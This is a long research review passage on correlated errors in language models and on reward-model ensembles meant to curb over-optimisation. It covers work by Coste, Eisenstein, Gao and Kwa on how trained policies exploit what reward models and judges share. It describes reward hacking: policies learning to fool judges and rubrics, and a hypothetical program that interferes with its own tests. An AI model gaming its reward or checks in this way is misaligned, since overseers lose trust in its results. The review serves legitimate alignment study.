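Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from general language models, which researchers can compare in large numbers because public leaderboards record their answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On the HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, against the 33% expected if models chose at random among the three wrong options. On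 a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models. Kim and colleagues' regression on the HELM data predicts that when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they give the same answer about 60% of the time. The prediction rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

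A third dataset is closer to reward modelling because it uses scores. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and defined a model's error as its rating minus a human's. For models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. Five reward models with that correlation would have an effective number of 1.4 independent models. The correlation is probably too high, because any mistake in the human rating shifts every model's error in the same direction, just as a flawed substitute for the true reward does.

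Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure called CAPA, which is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer when each draws from its own stated probabilities. Chance agreement is the probability that two independent models of the same accuracy would give the same answer if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. If two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 65%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, CAPA is about 0.42. A CAPA of zero means they agree no more than independent models would.

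Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On both question sets, CAPA rose with accuracy, so the more capable models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and using a different architecture did not seem enough to remove it. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the study does not establish what causes the trend.

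The same study shows that language models can overrate answers from models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge free-form answers from 39 others without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, the researchers also controlled for accuracy, which left correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although on the multiple-choice versions of the questions the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%.

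Some of this similarity may reflect the questions more than the models. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that both their measure and CAPA treat all wrong options alike. If one wrong option is much more tempting than the others, two unrelated models could both choose it. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) examines error consistency, the simpler measure that CAPA extends, in a comparison of vision models with people. In that comparison, the measure is a rescaled covariance between a model's successes and the proportion of people who get each item right, so a high value may mean only that the model and people find the same items hard. Goel and colleagues found only a slight increase in similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty does not explain their trend.

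Test formats can also create apparent patterns in errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked across 24 models for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, as they would if the questions required the same knowledge. Apart from general skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model. Little remained after Ali removed it. This weakens the idea that shared gaps in knowledge explain correlated mistakes, but it doesn't show that the mistakes are independent.

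A more basic problem is that a single similarity score combines good and bad outputs. Pessimism fails when all the models approve of a bad output, but only misses an opportunity when they all reject a good one. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that pairs of models with the same CAPA similarity score can have very different underlying correlations, depending on how often they approve. It recommends estimating the correlation separately for good and bad items, which requires labelled examples of both.

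### When every model is wrong

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures failures of a whole panel. Nine language models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. On RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two responses, the correlation was 0.44 and the effective number of judges was 2.0.

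All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. They gave a unanimous verdict on 319 items, and 29 of those verdicts (9.1%) were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. When each score is a simple yes or no, the minimum rule requires unanimous approval. Unanimity was much weaker evidence than nine independent opinions would have been, but it was still informative, because the majority was right on 91% of the unanimous items and only 63% of the others.

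Drawing judges from more families did not help much. Errors were only slightly more correlated between judges from the same family than between other pairs, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of judges fell to 1.9. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Reversing the order of the labels had almost no effect, so a preference for certain positions does not explain the result.

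Kohli also tested whether difficulty explains the correlation between judges' errors, by shuffling each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree. The correlation dropped from 0.39 to 0.06, which suggests that difficulty explains little of it. But people's disagreement is an imperfect guide to what models find difficult, and on ambiguous items the most common human label may not be the only reasonable one. Among the 179 items on which at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of judges was 2.7, somewhat higher but still far below nine.

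Correlations between pairs of reward models do not determine how often all the models in an ensemble err together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, applies a known mathematical fact to show this for any group of three or more models. Suppose that each of three reward models overrates half of all outputs, and that any two of them are independent. Three-quarters of outputs might be overrated by exactly two models and the rest by none. Alternatively, a quarter might be overrated by all three models and the rest by exactly one. The pairwise statistics are the same in both cases, but the minimum rule is safe in the first, because all three models never overrate the same output, and fails on a quarter of outputs in the second.

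Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, with a 95% interval from 3.0% to 8.1%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. It underestimated joint failures about 2.5-fold for the full pool but not for pairs, so the underestimate grew with the number of models. Its size also depends heavily on how the correlation is calculated. Treating right and wrong answers as ordinary ones and zeros gave a correlation of 0.53 and a spurious 32-fold underestimate, whereas the appropriate estimate of the underlying correlation was 0.78.

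A simple model from Chen explains why extra models stop helping. Suppose that a fraction π of items defeats every model, and that on the remaining items each of m models fails independently with probability α. All of them then fail at a rate of

π + (1 − π)αᵐ

If all the reward models fail together on 5% of items (π) and each fails independently on 20% of the rest (α), one model fails on 24% of items and five fail together on 5.03%. Fifty models still fail together on 5%, because adding models removes only the independent failures. If every reward model that designers could build from the available data overrated the same bad outputs, an ensemble of any size would overrate them too.

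The rate of joint failure also depends on the task. Chen tested 18 models on 63 programming problems, and all of them failed the same five. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models answered correctly, perhaps because some models guessed correctly. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, every model failed the same ten. A panel of five language models graded these free-form answers, so errors that the graders share could have affected the count of ten. All of these counts are small.

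Models can fail on the same problem without approving the same wrong answer. Sixty-seven models could give 67 different wrong answers to a mathematics problem, and a panel of them might then reject each one. Kohli's 29 unanimous mistakes are closer to the kind of error that could defeat pessimism, since all nine judges chose the same wrong label. But researchers assembled those items without trying to fool the judges, and outputs that fool all nine could be much more common among the candidates of an optimiser trained against the judges' combined score.

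## Experiments that trained policies against reward-model ensembles

Training a policy against an ensemble's combined score tests the ensemble more severely than a fixed set of questions does, because each update favours whatever the reward models overrate together. The best-known experiments date from 2022 and 2023 and used small language models. Newer experiments have larger policies and language-model judges, but few use a strictly pessimistic score.

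### Disagreement as a signal of error

Pessimism lowers a score where the reward models disagree, so it depends on the models disagreeing more where they are wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022) measured how far this holds in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, without training a policy. They built ensembles from copies of one pretrained language model. They gave each copy a new random final layer and trained all its weights on its own random resampling of human comparisons between summaries. To know the correct probability for every comparison, they first trained an "oracle" on the full set of human comparisons and used its predictions to label the ensembles' training data.

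The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, the highest value in the study. Disagreement therefore explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. Collecting labels where the models disagreed most improved accuracy no faster than collecting them at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are too similar, and suggested pretraining several models separately. They extrapolated that ensembles of thousands might be large enough.

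Ensembles did much better in a small artificial world. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) used a 20-by-20 grid divided by a wall into two rooms, where an agent earns reward for staying in one of them. The agent that gathered the training data rarely entered the other room, so the reward models had little evidence about that room and sometimes gave it a high reward. The researchers then froze the learned reward and trained new agents from scratch. With a single reward model, some new agents did substantially better than the original agent, but almost as many did substantially worse and earned close to nothing. With the average of five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the original.

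Averaging was enough here because the false rewards varied from one model to another and largely cancelled out. McKinney and colleagues caution that what helps in such a simple environment may not help at larger scale.

### Ensembles that prevented over-optimisation

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test with language models in 2023. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for the true reward. For each of 46,000 prompts, a language model generated two responses and the gold model labelled the better one. The researchers trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on these labels. In some experiments they first reversed 25% of the labels at random, to imitate disagreement among human raters.

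"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" (Coste et al., 2023) compared three rules for combining an ensemble's scores, under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In the main best-of-n experiments, each reward model had 44 million parameters. With 12,500 candidates per prompt, all three rules raised the final gold score over the average for a single reward model, by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. The gold score declined under the mean when the labels were noisy, but never under the minimum or the variance-penalised mean.

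Reward scores have no natural zero, so these percentages are harder to interpret than win rates. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the ensemble's choice higher than a single reward model's choice on about 58% of prompts, and the three rules were within half a point of one another. With reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, the win rate was 72% for the mean and 74% for the variance rule. Most of the benefit under best-of-n therefore came from having five models, and pessimism added little.

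Pessimism made more difference in reinforcement learning. The researchers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, for 3,000 steps. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, noisy labels and 6,000 steps, policies trained with the variance rule won 63% of comparisons against policies trained on single reward models, and those trained with the mean won 56%. Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, stopped over-optimisation under these rules without noticeably hurting performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered its final score.

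The reward models' disagreement during training helps explain this. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores rose about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the mean score, but only about 20% when the objective also penalised variance. Maximising the mean had led the policy towards outputs that some models overrated and others did not, which are the outputs pessimism can detect.

Coste and colleagues also extended one set of runs to 10,000 steps, with noisy labels and the small KL penalty. Performance stayed stable, and they suggested that it would remain close to optimal however far the optimisation went. The evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. A fixed KL penalty has a fixed optimal policy, and extra steps only bring the trained policy closer to it, so these runs don't test stronger optimisation than that penalty allows.

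Enlarging the ensemble from three to four members improved results noticeably, but a fifth usually added little. Correlated errors among the members could explain this, since Afrin and Shihab show that adding models with such errors soon stops helping.

### Failures that every reward model rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues, also in 2023, used real preference data and varied how closely related the reward models were. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. A "pretrain ensemble" has five reward models from different pretraining runs, and a "fine-tune ensemble" has five from the same pretraining run.

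The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR), replying in a conversation (Helpfulness), and writing news summaries that are consistent with the article (XSum/NLI). For XSum/NLI, the reward models learned from examples of logical inference instead of human preferences.

On TL;DR validation data, the 25 largest reward models were almost equally accurate, at about 71%. But their scores differed on summaries that one of them had selected. The summary that a reward model chose from 64 candidates scored 2.88 on that model, 2.63 on models from the same pretraining run and 2.35 on models from other runs. Comparing only models from the same pretraining run would therefore have shown less than half of the 0.53-point gap between the selecting model and models from other runs.

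A larger T5 model then judged how often the selected output beat one from the original policy. These are the win rates with 3-billion-parameter reward models:

| Score used for selection | TL;DR, best of 64 | Helpfulness, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tune ensemble, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Fine-tune ensemble, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
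| Pretrain ensemble, mean minus one standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Pretrain ensemble, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Pretraining each reward model separately helped on both tasks. Pessimism helped only on TL;DR with the smallest reward models, where the pessimistic rules did slightly better than the mean. In every other comparison the minimum did worse than the mean, probably because it depends on a single model's score for each output and so is noisier.

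Reinforcement learning moved the policy further from its starting point. With the smallest reward models, the policy over-optimised even pretrain ensembles. On Helpfulness, lowering the weight of the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 reduced the evaluator's score from 1.75 to 1.22 when the policy maximised the ensemble's mean. The score fell further, from 1.70 to 0.64, when the policy maximised the mean minus one standard deviation. With pretrain ensembles of the largest reward models, the score showed no such decline on either preference task, even at the weakest penalty tested.

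But that evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM-2, a language model not trained on those data, to compare the outputs. Its judgements showed more over-optimisation, with win rates that fell as the policy moved further from its starting point.

The researchers then looked for ways in which the trained policies' outputs had changed, using ensembles of 770-million-parameter reward models. They identified five patterns that the ensembles failed to prevent:

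- On Helpfulness, the share of replies in list format rose to about 50%. It was about 8% in the preference data, among preferred and rejected replies alike.
- On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length, and the longest stretch of text copied from the post also doubled.
- On XSum/NLI, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes factual mistakes less likely but also makes a summary less informative.

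These runs maximised the ensemble's mean score, so they do not directly test a pessimistic score. Using the minimum instead might have helped with lists, because only three of the five reward models produced a similar rise when used alone. It would probably not have helped with length or missing numbers, because training against any one of the five had the same effect.

Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected outputs but underestimate it far from the training data. Preferred summaries on TL;DR were slightly longer than rejected ones. Every reward model can learn that pattern and then apply it to summaries much longer than any in the training data.

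Pessimism has trouble with this because the reward models' disagreement can grow much more slowly than their mean score. Suppose that five reward models add 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10 points for every hundred extra words. The mean then grows by 1 point per hundred words and the standard deviation by only 0.07. The minimum rises by 0.90 points per hundred words without limit, and the mean minus one standard deviation rises by 0.93. Coste and colleagues' rule subtracts a multiple of the variance, which grows with the square of the length, so its score eventually falls. With their multiplier of 0.5, the score peaks at 20,000 extra words.

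### Why the two studies reached different verdicts

Coste and colleagues concluded that pessimistic ensembles practically eliminate over-optimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles only reduce it. One reason they differ is that in the first study the gold model both produced the labels and judged the results, so any preference it had, such as for long answers, was correct by definition. The reward models could be wrong only because they were small, had limited data or had learned from reversed labels.

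Randomly reversing labels does not consistently favour any kind of output, and it made the reward models disagree much more from the start. Coste and colleagues found over-optimisation under best-of-n hard to observe without these reversals, so their best-of-n experiments mostly tested pessimism on errors that cause disagreement. Human labels can also contain consistent tendencies, such as a slight preference for longer outputs, which cause little disagreement.

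The studies also judged success differently. Coste and colleagues checked whether the gold score fell during training. Eisenstein and colleagues' ensemble would have passed that test on TL;DR, because its score from the T5 evaluator was highest under the weakest KL penalty, even though summaries doubled in length under that penalty. The researchers could see this problem only by measuring the outputs themselves.

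Longer summaries are not always worse, and both studies used models to judge the final outputs, so neither settles how people would have rated them. Coste and colleagues' sample answers do show that an answer can make a good impression and still contain an error. Asked for the airport nearest to Seattle, the policy trained with the variance rule named the right one but placed it about 70 miles east of the city, when it is less than 20 miles to the south. The answer was much better than the repetitive text produced with a single reward model. The policy may be too small to have learned the distance, but a gold reward model could easily miss the mistake too.

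Neither search strength nor ensemble type explains the disagreement under best-of-n. Eisenstein and colleagues drew at most 64 candidates, for a KL divergence of about 3.2 nats, while Coste and colleagues searched harder, reaching 8.4 nats. Coste and colleagues also used fine-tune ensembles, which were the weaker kind in Eisenstein and colleagues' study.

### Larger policies and language-model judges

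Pretraining five models from scratch is expensive, so later work has looked for cheaper ensembles. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several versions. Some give one shared network several final layers, and others add a separate set of small weight matrices, called a LoRA adapter, for each member. In one comparison it cites, the LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better. However, sharing a network gives the members more in common. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares the main methods of estimating reward uncertainty and finds that model size and initialisation (the starting weights) have the largest effect on accuracy and calibration. This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion that the choice of starting model matters.

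Among recent results, the PEPO experiments favour pessimism, but those with general language models as judges are less encouraging.

In its over-optimised mathematics run, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against four evaluators from different model families, one of which was the policy itself. The reward was the average logarithm of each evaluator's probability that the answer was correct, so one very low probability reduces it sharply. If three evaluators put the probability at 0.99 and the fourth at 0.01, the ordinary average is about 0.75, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 0.31. Accuracy still collapsed late in training, as it had with a single evaluator, because the policy had learned formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators approved even when the solution was wrong.

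The word "most" leaves open whether a strict minimum would have prevented the collapse. Giving the evaluator the correct answers to a small share of the questions helped more than adding evaluators. Accuracy remained stable when its prompt included the answers to 10% of the questions, and declined only slightly with 1%.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, examined what a policy learns from a judge's mistakes. In 814 runs, they trained two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The models earned 1 point for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and half a point for abstaining. At its normal threshold, one typical judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the trained models never learned to abstain, so the researchers made the judges stricter.

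The strict judges often rejected correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. The 750 training questions included twelve of this kind that the policy already answered correctly. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of these answers, and training on its verdicts made policies refuse 85% and 95% of the held-out questions about former-state capitals that they had previously answered correctly. The vote failed because the judges' errors were correlated. When one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three usually did too.

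The judges underrated good answers, which is the opposite of the error that breaks coverage. As a result, the policy lost useful behaviour but did not learn to produce bad outputs. Stricter pessimism would make the loss worse, since requiring all five judges to approve would reject at least as many correct answers at the same thresholds. When Claude Sonnet 5.5, a more accurate judge, was used alone at its normal threshold, the policies abstained usefully and still answered these questions.

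Yue and Vance also found, reassuringly, that the overrating of wrong answers mostly didn't carry over to new questions. On training questions, the judge used to train a policy accepted that policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was only 3 points, so the policy had mostly memorised individual answers that happened to earn a reward. However, the form of answers did carry over. When a grader favoured long answers, the policy gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Lists, length and copying, which Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles failed to prevent, are also matters of form.

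Rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a judge to check, introduce another shared error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic graders, describes an experiment that trained a model on medical questions. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that did not deserve credit grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge. Yet judges without the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, which suggests that the rubric itself rewarded the wrong things. An ensemble of judges that all apply the same rubric would not solve that problem.

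The review also describes policies that learned to fool the gold judge, which researchers used as a substitute for the truth. The training judges in that experiment reasoned before scoring, and the policy reached an 89.6% win rate on creative writing in Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark graded by language models. Researchers relying on the gold judge alone would have counted this as a success. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stronger check, the unanimous verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. This panel only evaluates the policies, which train against other judges, so training doesn't directly reward them for fooling it.

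Scores on a fixed test also poorly predict how a reward will perform in training. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the reward model with the highest validation error did not suffer over-optimisation, while some with lower error did. *Checking the Checkers* cites a checklist-based judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench but trained better policies.

### Distance from frontier systems

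The policies in these experiments were much smaller than current frontier systems. Coste and colleagues' policy had 1.4 billion parameters. Eisenstein and colleagues used a T5 model with 770 million parameters for summaries and the smallest PaLM-2 model for conversation. Newer policies have 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest in the rubric experiments has 32 billion. Yue and Vance used a frontier model only as a judge, because it was much stronger than the models they were training.

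The results also show no simple trend with size. Larger reward models made ensembles more reliable in both 2023 studies, but in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments the gap between reward models with different pretraining did not disappear as the models grew. In Coste and colleagues' main experiments, the policy had 1.4 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as each reward model. That ratio makes the test demanding in one respect, but a policy of that size has limited ability to find subtle errors. Coste and colleagues also kept the reward models fixed throughout, whereas developers can retrain theirs on failures they discover.

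The tasks in these experiments were mainly summarisation, chat, factual questions and school mathematics, where a careful reader could usually find a mistake within minutes. Frontier systems now also do much work that is harder to check, such as writing large programs and carrying out long tasks with software tools, and a person may have no quick way to tell whether a highly rated result is good.

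## How a stronger optimiser changes the risk

The published experiments used policies much weaker than frontier systems, so whether their results apply to those systems depends on what changes as an optimiser gets stronger. A stronger optimiser might examine more candidates, adapt its search to earlier scores, or produce outcomes that weaker systems could not. The known mathematical bounds cover some of these changes better than others.

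### More candidates, adaptive search and wider reach

In best-of-n, the optimiser's strength is the number of candidates. Adaptive search, as in reinforcement learning, uses earlier scores to choose what to try next. Suppose that the reward models favour long summaries and that the policy almost never writes one twice the usual length. Training can still reach that length gradually, by favouring summaries 5% longer than usual, which are common, then summaries 5% longer than those, and so on. After 15 such steps, the length has more than doubled.

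A more capable system may also be able to produce outputs that a weaker system would not produce in any realistic number of draws. For example, it might write a false proof whose mistake expert readers miss, or a program that interferes with the tests meant to check it.

Many of the bounds cover only optimisers that get stronger by sampling more candidates. Huang and colleagues assume a fixed starting policy in their analysis of best-of-n, and Afrin and Shihab's √(log K) limit on overstatement does not cover a policy that has learned what the evaluators overrate. Bounds based on KL divergence also cover adaptive search, because they apply to every policy within a given distance of the starting policy, however the optimiser found it.

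KL bounds protect much less against wider reach, because they measure distance from the starting policy, and a more capable system has a different starting policy. A policy that always gives one particular output has a KL divergence of log(1/q) from the starting policy, where q is the output's probability under the starting policy. If q is one in a billion, the divergence is 20.7 nats. If a more capable model already gives the output once in 1,000 draws, the divergence is only 6.9 nats. A limit of 10 nats would prevent the first model from always giving the output, but not the second.

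The coverage lemma applies to all three kinds of strength, but coverage itself becomes more demanding as the optimiser's reach grows.

### Curves of true reward against optimisation

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements in 2022, using models from the GPT-3 series. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the reward models under test had between 3 million and 3 billion. They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's true reward to zero. With a and b as fitted constants, the true reward under best-of-n followed

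R(d) = d(a − b·d)

and under reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants differ between the two methods. A larger a means faster improvement, and a larger b means that the improvement runs out sooner.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the true reward is a²/(4b), and returns to zero at twice that distance. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, it peaks at a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 candidates, and returns to zero at 16 nats, or about 24 million candidates. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the true reward is b times d. It returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

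Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula had no comparable test, and it cannot be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. In those experiments, models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length.

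Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the true reward peaked later and higher. Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. The true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, with almost the same gap between the learned score and the true reward. This is some evidence that a more capable policy does not automatically over-optimise more, but it comes from only two sizes. Gao and colleagues also considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

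Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping. It only made the policy stop sooner on the same curve of true reward against distance moved. KL divergence is an unreliable way to compare the strength of different methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same rise in score, and they note that a tiny, well-aimed change to a policy could substantially alter its behaviour while barely increasing the KL divergence.

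A follow-up by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examines how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the true reward of each response is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that a policy with a KL budget of K and M comparisons to learn from cannot improve on the starting policy by more than

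σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger KL budget does not raise this limit. More data raises it very slowly. Even with p at 1, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the data part of the limit by only 8%.

This limit holds for any way of using the comparisons, including pessimism. Once the data run out, a pessimistic score can at best preserve the gain the policy has already made. The model's assumption that a comparison gives no information about other responses is severe, since real reward models generalise.

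Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With up to 8,192 candidates per prompt, the highest true reward grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest reward models, the data were also consistent with growth proportional to log M. All candidates came from one fixed policy, so the experiments do not test adaptive training. They also do not test wider reach, which a related theorem by Marklund and colleagues links to catastrophe.

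### Heavy and light tails

Whether a KL limit contains a strong optimiser depends on how rare very large errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the learned score as the sum of the true reward and an error. They then examine how these quantities vary over the outputs of the starting policy. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In symbols,

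exp(s·x) · P(value > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every s > 0

Otherwise it is light-tailed. A bell curve is light-tailed, while a quantity that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ is heavy-tailed.

Suppose that the true reward is light-tailed but errors make the learned score heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies then have an average score as high as anyone likes and a KL divergence as small as anyone likes, with practically no gain in true reward. The proof constructs such a policy:

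1. Choose a high threshold t and a target gain c.
2. Raise the total probability of all outputs that score above t to c/t, and scale down the other outputs slightly to compensate.
3. The average score rises by roughly c or more, because outputs with a combined probability of c/t each score more than t.
4. The KL divergence is approximately (c/t) · log[(c/t)/P(score > t)]. For a heavy-tailed score the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as t increases.

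For example, suppose the score exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1, and c is 10. With a threshold of 1,000, outputs above the threshold start with a probability of one in a billion. Raising this to 1% adds about 15 points to the average score and produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original policy. With a threshold of one million, the new policy produces outputs above the threshold only once in 100,000 draws. The average score still rises by about 15 points, but the KL divergence falls to 0.0003 nats.

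This last policy behaves almost exactly like the starting policy. If the true reward follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, its average can change by at most √(2K), which is 0.024 when K is 0.0003. This limit would not hold if the true reward had a heavy tail on the bad side, because one output in 100,000 could then do enormous harm.

The outcome can be much better when errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward is unbounded, then loosening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. For example, if both are normally distributed and the KL penalty has weight β, the optimal policy raises the average true reward by its variance divided by β, and the average error by the error's variance divided by β. If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the score is true reward,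 however small β becomes.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues give an example of what can happen without it. The true reward follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The score equals the true reward except when the true reward is between −1 and 1, where the score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. Yet nearly all the most extreme scores belong to outputs in that range, so selecting for higher scores cannot raise the average true reward much above 1.

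To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a small Llama chat model. Starling's scores for the Llama texts and the smaller reward model's scores for random tokens both looked close to a bell curve. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

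Sampling reveals little about extreme values, so they also ran an adaptive search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored about 2.6 points above the Llama model's average, but the Llama model would have produced it with a probability of roughly e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain 0.026 points on average, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model. In the heavy-tailed example above, the policy gained 15 points with a divergence of 0.15 nats.

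These results suggest, but do not prove, that catastrophic failures of this kind were not easy to reach in those two models. The search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and the researchers observed the scores but not the errors. Independent light-tailed errors would not make the true reward fall, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors and true reward are not independent, perhaps because outputs with large errors tend to have features that people dislike.

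The heavy-tailed result shows that bad policies exist within a small KL budget, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that with a fixed KL weight, the score and the KL divergence will usually grow together. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a target. Once a policy reaches that target, the easiest way to raise the score further may be to make rare exploits more extreme. Putting a ceiling on the score removes the heavy tail, but it also misrepresents the true reward if that reward has very large values, as a trading system's profits do.

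### The tail that matters for pessimism

Kwa and colleagues analyse a single learned score. Taking the minimum score across an ensemble does not reduce any error that all its reward models share. If that shared error has a heavy tail and the models' individual errors do not offset it, the construction above also works against the minimum, however many models the ensemble has.

Taking the minimum across several reward models reduces the errors specific to each one, but by how much depends on the type of search. Suppose each of five reward models has an independent error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³. All five then exceed x with probability 1/x¹⁵. For errors above 1,000, that is one output in 10⁴⁵, compared with one in a billion for a single model, so no practical amount of sampling would find one. The protection is much weaker in terms of KL divergence, which depends on the logarithm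 of the starting probability. Raising the probability of such outputs to 1% requires about 1 nat with five models, compared with 0.15 nats with one. An adaptive search that can reach these outputs could therefore still exploit them under a tight KL limit.

If the pessimistic score is the mean of five reward models' scores minus one standard deviation, an optimiser can gain from a large error that only three of the models share. When one model overrates an output by a large amount x, the mean rises by 0.2x and the standard deviation by about 0.4x, so the pessimistic score falls. It also falls when two models make the same error. When three do, the mean rises by 0.6x and the standard deviation by only about 0.49x, so the score rises. If the minimum is used instead, a large error raises the score only when all five models share it.

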